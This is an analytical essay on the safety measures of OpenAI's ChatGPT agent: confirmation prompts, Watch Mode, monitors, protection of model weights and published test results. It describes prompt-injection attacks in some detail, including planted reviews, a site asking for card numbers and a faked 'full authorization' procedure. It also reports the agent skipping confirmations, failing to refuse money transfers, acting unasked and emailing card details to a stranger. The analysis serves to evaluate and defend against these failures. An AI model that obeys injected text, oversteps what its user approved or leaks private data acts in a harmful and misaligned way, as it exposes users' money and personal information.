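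Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, thought OpenAI had published a reasonable plan for addressing misuse and decent evidence that its safeguards were "pretty robust", but not a complete and valid case for safety.

OpenAI did not rule out another universal jailbreak, but called the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized" because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, users looking for one might get banned, and the company expected to discover and fix jailbreaks that became public. The last reason is the weakest, because hobbyists and bounty hunters have reasons to report what they find, but someone planning an attack would keep it secret. OpenAI would then have to spot the jailbreak in its own traffic, using systems that the jailbreak had presumably evaded. UK AISI's experience suggests that the attacker would leave traces while developing the jailbreak. That makes OpenAI's position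 reasonable, but still well short of Heidecke's standard of near perfection.

Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the classifier, the monitor or the bans, and could train away its refusals. OpenAI briefly described how it guards against theft, listing access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and teams that watch for intruders and disloyal insiders. Much of this description repeated the June post almost word for word.

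Stein-Perlman found nothing substantive in this. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to believe it met its own High standard for security, but did not say so explicitly or specify which kinds of attackers it could keep out. He guessed that its protection was slightly above level 2 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, though OpenAI had published too little for outsiders to make a much better estimate. He thought level 3 was appropriate for models of that time, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

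## Confirmation prompts and the user's part in safety

The biological safeguards protected the public from malicious users. In everyday tasks such as shopping, the user was more likely to be the victim, and OpenAI relied on the user to catch much of what went wrong. OpenAI told users in the launch post, "You're always in control." The agent would ask permission before any consequential action, and the user could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop it at any point.

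### Three dangers and their controls

In the system card, OpenAI described three ways a task could go wrong. The agent might make a mistake, such as buying the wrong product or typing private details into a form. An outsider might redirect it through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email so that the agent follows them as if they were part of its job. Or the user might ask for something OpenAI's rules forbid.

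| Danger | Controls |
|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | Confirmation prompts, Watch Mode |
| An outsider redirects the agent | Safety training, automated monitors and filters, confirmation prompts, Watch Mode, limits on the terminal's network access, memory switched off |
| The user asks for something forbidden | Training to refuse, Watch Mode |

A confirmation prompt pauses the agent before it finalises an action that affects the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Watch Mode starts when the agent uses the visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as an email or bank account, and stays on for the rest of the task. It pauses the agent if the user goes idle or leaves the conversation.

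Two of the controls against prompt injection limited what an attacker could steal or send out. At launch, terminal commands could use the network only to fetch images and certain datasets, such as official government ones. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user from earlier conversations, so that attackers could not use hidden instructions to extract those facts.

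Users could also take over the browser to enter a password or card number themselves. OpenAI promised not to collect or store what they typed, reasoning that the model didn't need it and was safer not seeing it. This kept the agent from leaking the password, but it could still act inside the account once the user had logged in, and logins could outlast the task. One early user quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* was still logged into LinkedIn almost an hour later. OpenAI provided a one-click setting that deleted all browsing data and logged the user out everywhere.

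Confirmation prompts and Watch Mode prevent ordinary mistakes only if the user notices them. Confirmation prompts also don't stop deliberate misuse, since a user who asks for something forbidden will approve it. For these requests, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse tasks such as gambling, buying regulated goods, transferring money between accounts and finding private information about people. OpenAI also blocked some websites and reviewed usage for abuse. Watch Mode presumably slows misuse because the user has to keep watching.

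### What the leads and Altman said

Fulford worried that the agent, unlike the read-only deep research, could do harm while carrying out a task, as in her example of the hundred purchases. Checking the result at the end is too late then, because the money has already been spent.

She told Sequoia Capital that the team had modelled the agent on a colleague who takes a request over Slack. A colleague might reply with a question, ask you to sign in, or check that they are allowed to go ahead. The agent would likewise ask before any "destructive action". Chu compared following its work on screen to looking over a coworker's shoulder, with the option of taking over.

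According to TechRadar, the presenters said in the livestream that they had trained the model to ask the user before the last steps of a task, giving the user a chance to catch a typo in an email. In *OpenAI Livestream*, a viewer's notes on the broadcast, Kellogg (2025) pointed out that this was a trained habit and "not guaranteed", though users could probably rely on it.

Chu warned about prompt injection during the livestream. In his example, reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT Agent shows that there’s a whole new world of AI security*, a malicious website asks the agent for the user's credit card number, supposedly to help with the task. The agent, being "trained to be helpful, might decide that's a good idea". OpenAI had therefore trained it to ignore suspicious instructions and added monitors that could stop it.

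Chu compared this monitoring to antivirus software, because it runs all the time and the team can update it after discovering a new attack. "Of course, we can't catch everything," he added. The comparison is apt, and it extends to a weakness of antivirus software, whose updates often arrive after a new attack has hit someone.

Altman was blunter in a launch-day post on X, writing that he would describe the agent to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental" but would not yet use it for "high-stakes uses or with a lot of personal information", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025). He said OpenAI would "warn users heavily" and leave them free to act carefully. He recommended giving the agent only the access it needed for each task. He advised against, for example, telling it to handle all your email without oversight, because a malicious message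 could trick it into revealing private data.

This fits poorly with the launch post, which suggested using the agent to summarise an inbox, prepare for client meetings from a calendar, and book travel. All of these tasks involve personal information, and some involve spending money. Kumar had been similarly frank in January, when he presented Operator with the computer-using agent team. He said that Operator made mistakes, "sometimes embarrassing ones", according to GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator*.

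Altman justified launching anyway by saying that OpenAI needed to "begin learning from contact with reality" while people adopted the tools slowly. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* accepted that this might be necessary but replied that, with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, there would almost certainly be real victims. That number overstates the initial exposure, since only paying subscribers had the agent and most of them got 40 messages a month. But the objection applies even with fewer users, because some of what OpenAI learned would come from things going wrong for its customers.

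### Booking a restaurant, step by step

Sun's example of finding and booking a restaurant shows when the controls apply. A user might ask the agent to book dinner for six on Friday and tell the other guests.

1. The agent may first ask a question, such as which part of town to search. It does this only when it needs to.
2. It reads reviews in the text browser and looks at photographs in the visual one. It needs no permission for this because reading changes nothing. But reading is also how it encounters hidden instructions.
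3. If the user has connected a calendar, the agent can check whether Friday is free.
4. If the booking site requires an account, the agent stops and asks the user to log in by taking over the browser.
5. It fills in the date, a name and a phone number. OpenAI treats revealing private data that the user didn't expect to share as a mistake, so the agent should stop and ask if the form wants something unusual.
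6. Before it presses the final button, it should show a confirmation prompt. The user can check the date and the number of guests, and then approve, correct or cancel.
7. To tell the other guests, it opens the user's email in the visual browser. Watch Mode begins, so the user has to stay with the conversation, and the agent should ask again before it sends anything.

The user therefore has to step in perhaps three times during a smooth booking, to log in, approve the table and supervise the email. Two early reports in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* describe similar handovers. Timothy Lee had the agent order a replacement lightbulb from a picture and gave the final approval himself. Aldo Cortesi let it compare prices and fill a shopping cart, then entered his card details himself. He estimated he had saved $80.

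### How often the agent asked, resisted and refused

OpenAI published several test results beside those of Operator, including the later version of Operator that ran on o3. Higher is better throughout.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
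| Protecting data that the agent would have to go and fetch | 67% | 75% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% |

The agent improved on one of these five measures and got worse on four, though the drops on asking for confirmation and on protecting data in the conversation were small.

A confirmation rate of 91.0% means that out of 1,000 actions that should have triggered a prompt, 90 went ahead without one. For Operator, the agent's predecessor, the number was 79. OpenAI called 91.0% an underestimate because a large fraction of the failures were test errors, but it did not say how large. If half were errors, the true number would be 45 in 1,000. The same flaw may also have lowered Operator's score, so the correction is no reason to think the agent was better than Operator at asking for confirmation.

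The agent asked for confirmation much more reliably before actions OpenAI considered critical. It asked every time before completing a financial transaction or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. So the missed prompts were mostly for less serious actions. These would probably include a free restaurant booking, but a booking with a deposit would count as a financial transaction.

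OpenAI also tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of leaking sensitive data, and it passed all eight. Eight tasks are too few to show much, because an agent that leaked data in 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about one time in 17.

On high-stakes financial tasks, mainly transfers between accounts, the agent failed to refuse 11% of requests, over five times Operator's rate. This is a clear step backwards on a rule that OpenAI advertised in the launch post. The agent would probably still ask for approval before moving any money, which may limit the harm, but OpenAI wanted it to refuse because it considered such transfers too risky even with the user's consent.

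The data-theft results are the most worrying. Attacks that tried to make the agent fetch private information and send it out succeeded against the model 33% of the time, compared with 25% for Operator. The attacks were based on what red teamers had found, so the 33% rate does not apply to ordinary web pages. The test also covered only the model, without the monitors, confirmation prompts or other defences. To bring 33% down to 1%, those defences would have to stop about 97% of the attacks that got past the model. They may have done so, but at launch OpenAI gave no success rate for attacks on the whole system.

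### Whether the user is always in control

OpenAI promises that users can step in at any time and that the agent asks before doing anything important. Stepping in depends on the user being present and the agent being slow enough to stop. In his one serious attempt to use the agent, Mowshowitz found that the feature for interrupting it with corrections didn't seem to work properly.

A user writing in the newsletter AI SPRINT described a worse failure. The user had asked the agent to find credit card details in a Gmail inbox and email them back. The agent warned the user to monitor it, then got one letter of the address wrong and sent the details to a stranger before the user could step in. This single unverified account does not show how common such failures were, but it is a plausible example of how supervision can fail even when the user is watching.

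The second part of the promise is only useful if people read the prompts. Someone who has approved twenty harmless requests may well approve the next one out of habit. The chance of catching a mistake is roughly the chance that the agent asks, multiplied by the chance that the user notices the problem. If the agent asks 91% of the time and users notice 70% of problems, they catch about 64% of mistakes. If the agent asks every time, but the extra prompts make users less attentive and they notice only 60% of problems, they catch fewer mistakes, about 60%.

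The 70% and 60% are made up, because OpenAI did not publish the real numbers. It measured how often the agent failed to ask for confirmation, but not how often it asked needlessly or how often users spotted an error in a prompt. The livestream suggests that users may miss errors, since the presenters did not point out a baseball stop in the Gulf of Mexico.

Even an attentive user can approve a bad action if the problem lies in what the agent read earlier. OpenAI listed wrong answers as a possible result of prompt injection. In a plain-language explainer, it gives the example of instructions hidden in a comment or review that trick an AI into recommending the wrong listing. In the restaurant case, the confirmation prompt would look normal. It would show the correct date and number of guests, along with a restaurant that the agent chose because of a planted review.

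The agent also has to recognise when an action is important enough to ask about. PC Gamer wondered how narrowly OpenAI defined "real-world consequences", and whether a terrible plan for a date would count. Mowshowitz thought the agent's overeagerness was the biggest risk for most users, and he quoted a user who said the agent had issued a command on his behalf that he never wrote.

Prompt injection makes this problem harder, because the attacker is trying to fool the same model that decides whether to ask the user. OpenAI later described a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that faked the user's permission. Text posing as an office procedure claimed that the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles. In tests where the user asked for deep research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

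OpenAI's answer to these problems is that no single control has to work every time. It said confirmation further reduced risk on top of training and monitoring, and Chu described many measures that the team had combined. This is a good answer for prompt injection, since a separate monitor can stop the agent even after an attacker has fooled it. It is weaker for ordinary mistakes, where OpenAI listed only confirmation prompts, which fail when the user is distracted, and Watch Mode, which covers only sensitive sites.

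The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security vulnerabilities in the agent and used them in an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

OpenAI's claim that users were "always in control" was therefore too strong. Users usually had a chance to stop an important action, and almost always had one when money was involved, but they did not always have enough information to know they should. OpenAI was more careful later in the same launch post, acknowledging that the agent's overall risk was higher than Operator's even with the new safeguards.

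### How the oversight changed

OpenAI planned to keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users after launch, so that the agent would become more useful while staying safe. Altman said at the end of the livestream that the many warnings would relax over time. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it might revisit Watch Mode, the terminal's network limits and the decision to switch off memory, but it did not say this about confirmation prompts.

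Fulford had similar ambitions. She told Sequoia Capital that memory and personalization would be very important for agents, and that a future agent should do things for users without being asked. Both changes would make the product more convenient, but memory and personalization would bring back the personal data that OpenAI had removed from an attacker's reach, and an agent that acted unasked would take away even the user's decision to start a task.

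OpenAI continued Chu's antivirus approach in its later products. After a new class of prompt injection attacks was discovered, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI still described prompt injection as one of the most significant risks it was defending against.

ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT agent, still asks for confirmation before completing a reservation or payment. But OpenAI also invites users to step away while ChatGPT Work continues on a signed-in website, which is looser than Watch Mode, at least on the sites where the invitation applies. It is unclear whether ChatGPT Work still pauses on email and banking pages when the user leaves, or whether any of the launch limits on memory and the terminal remain.

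Altman's advice loosened too. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July 2026 he suggested connecting ChatGPT Work to the family's calendars, telling it about the children's interests, and having it make a daily podcast for the drive to school. A bad podcast would do little harm, but a family's calendars contain a good deal of the personal information he had advised people to keep away from the agent a year earlier.
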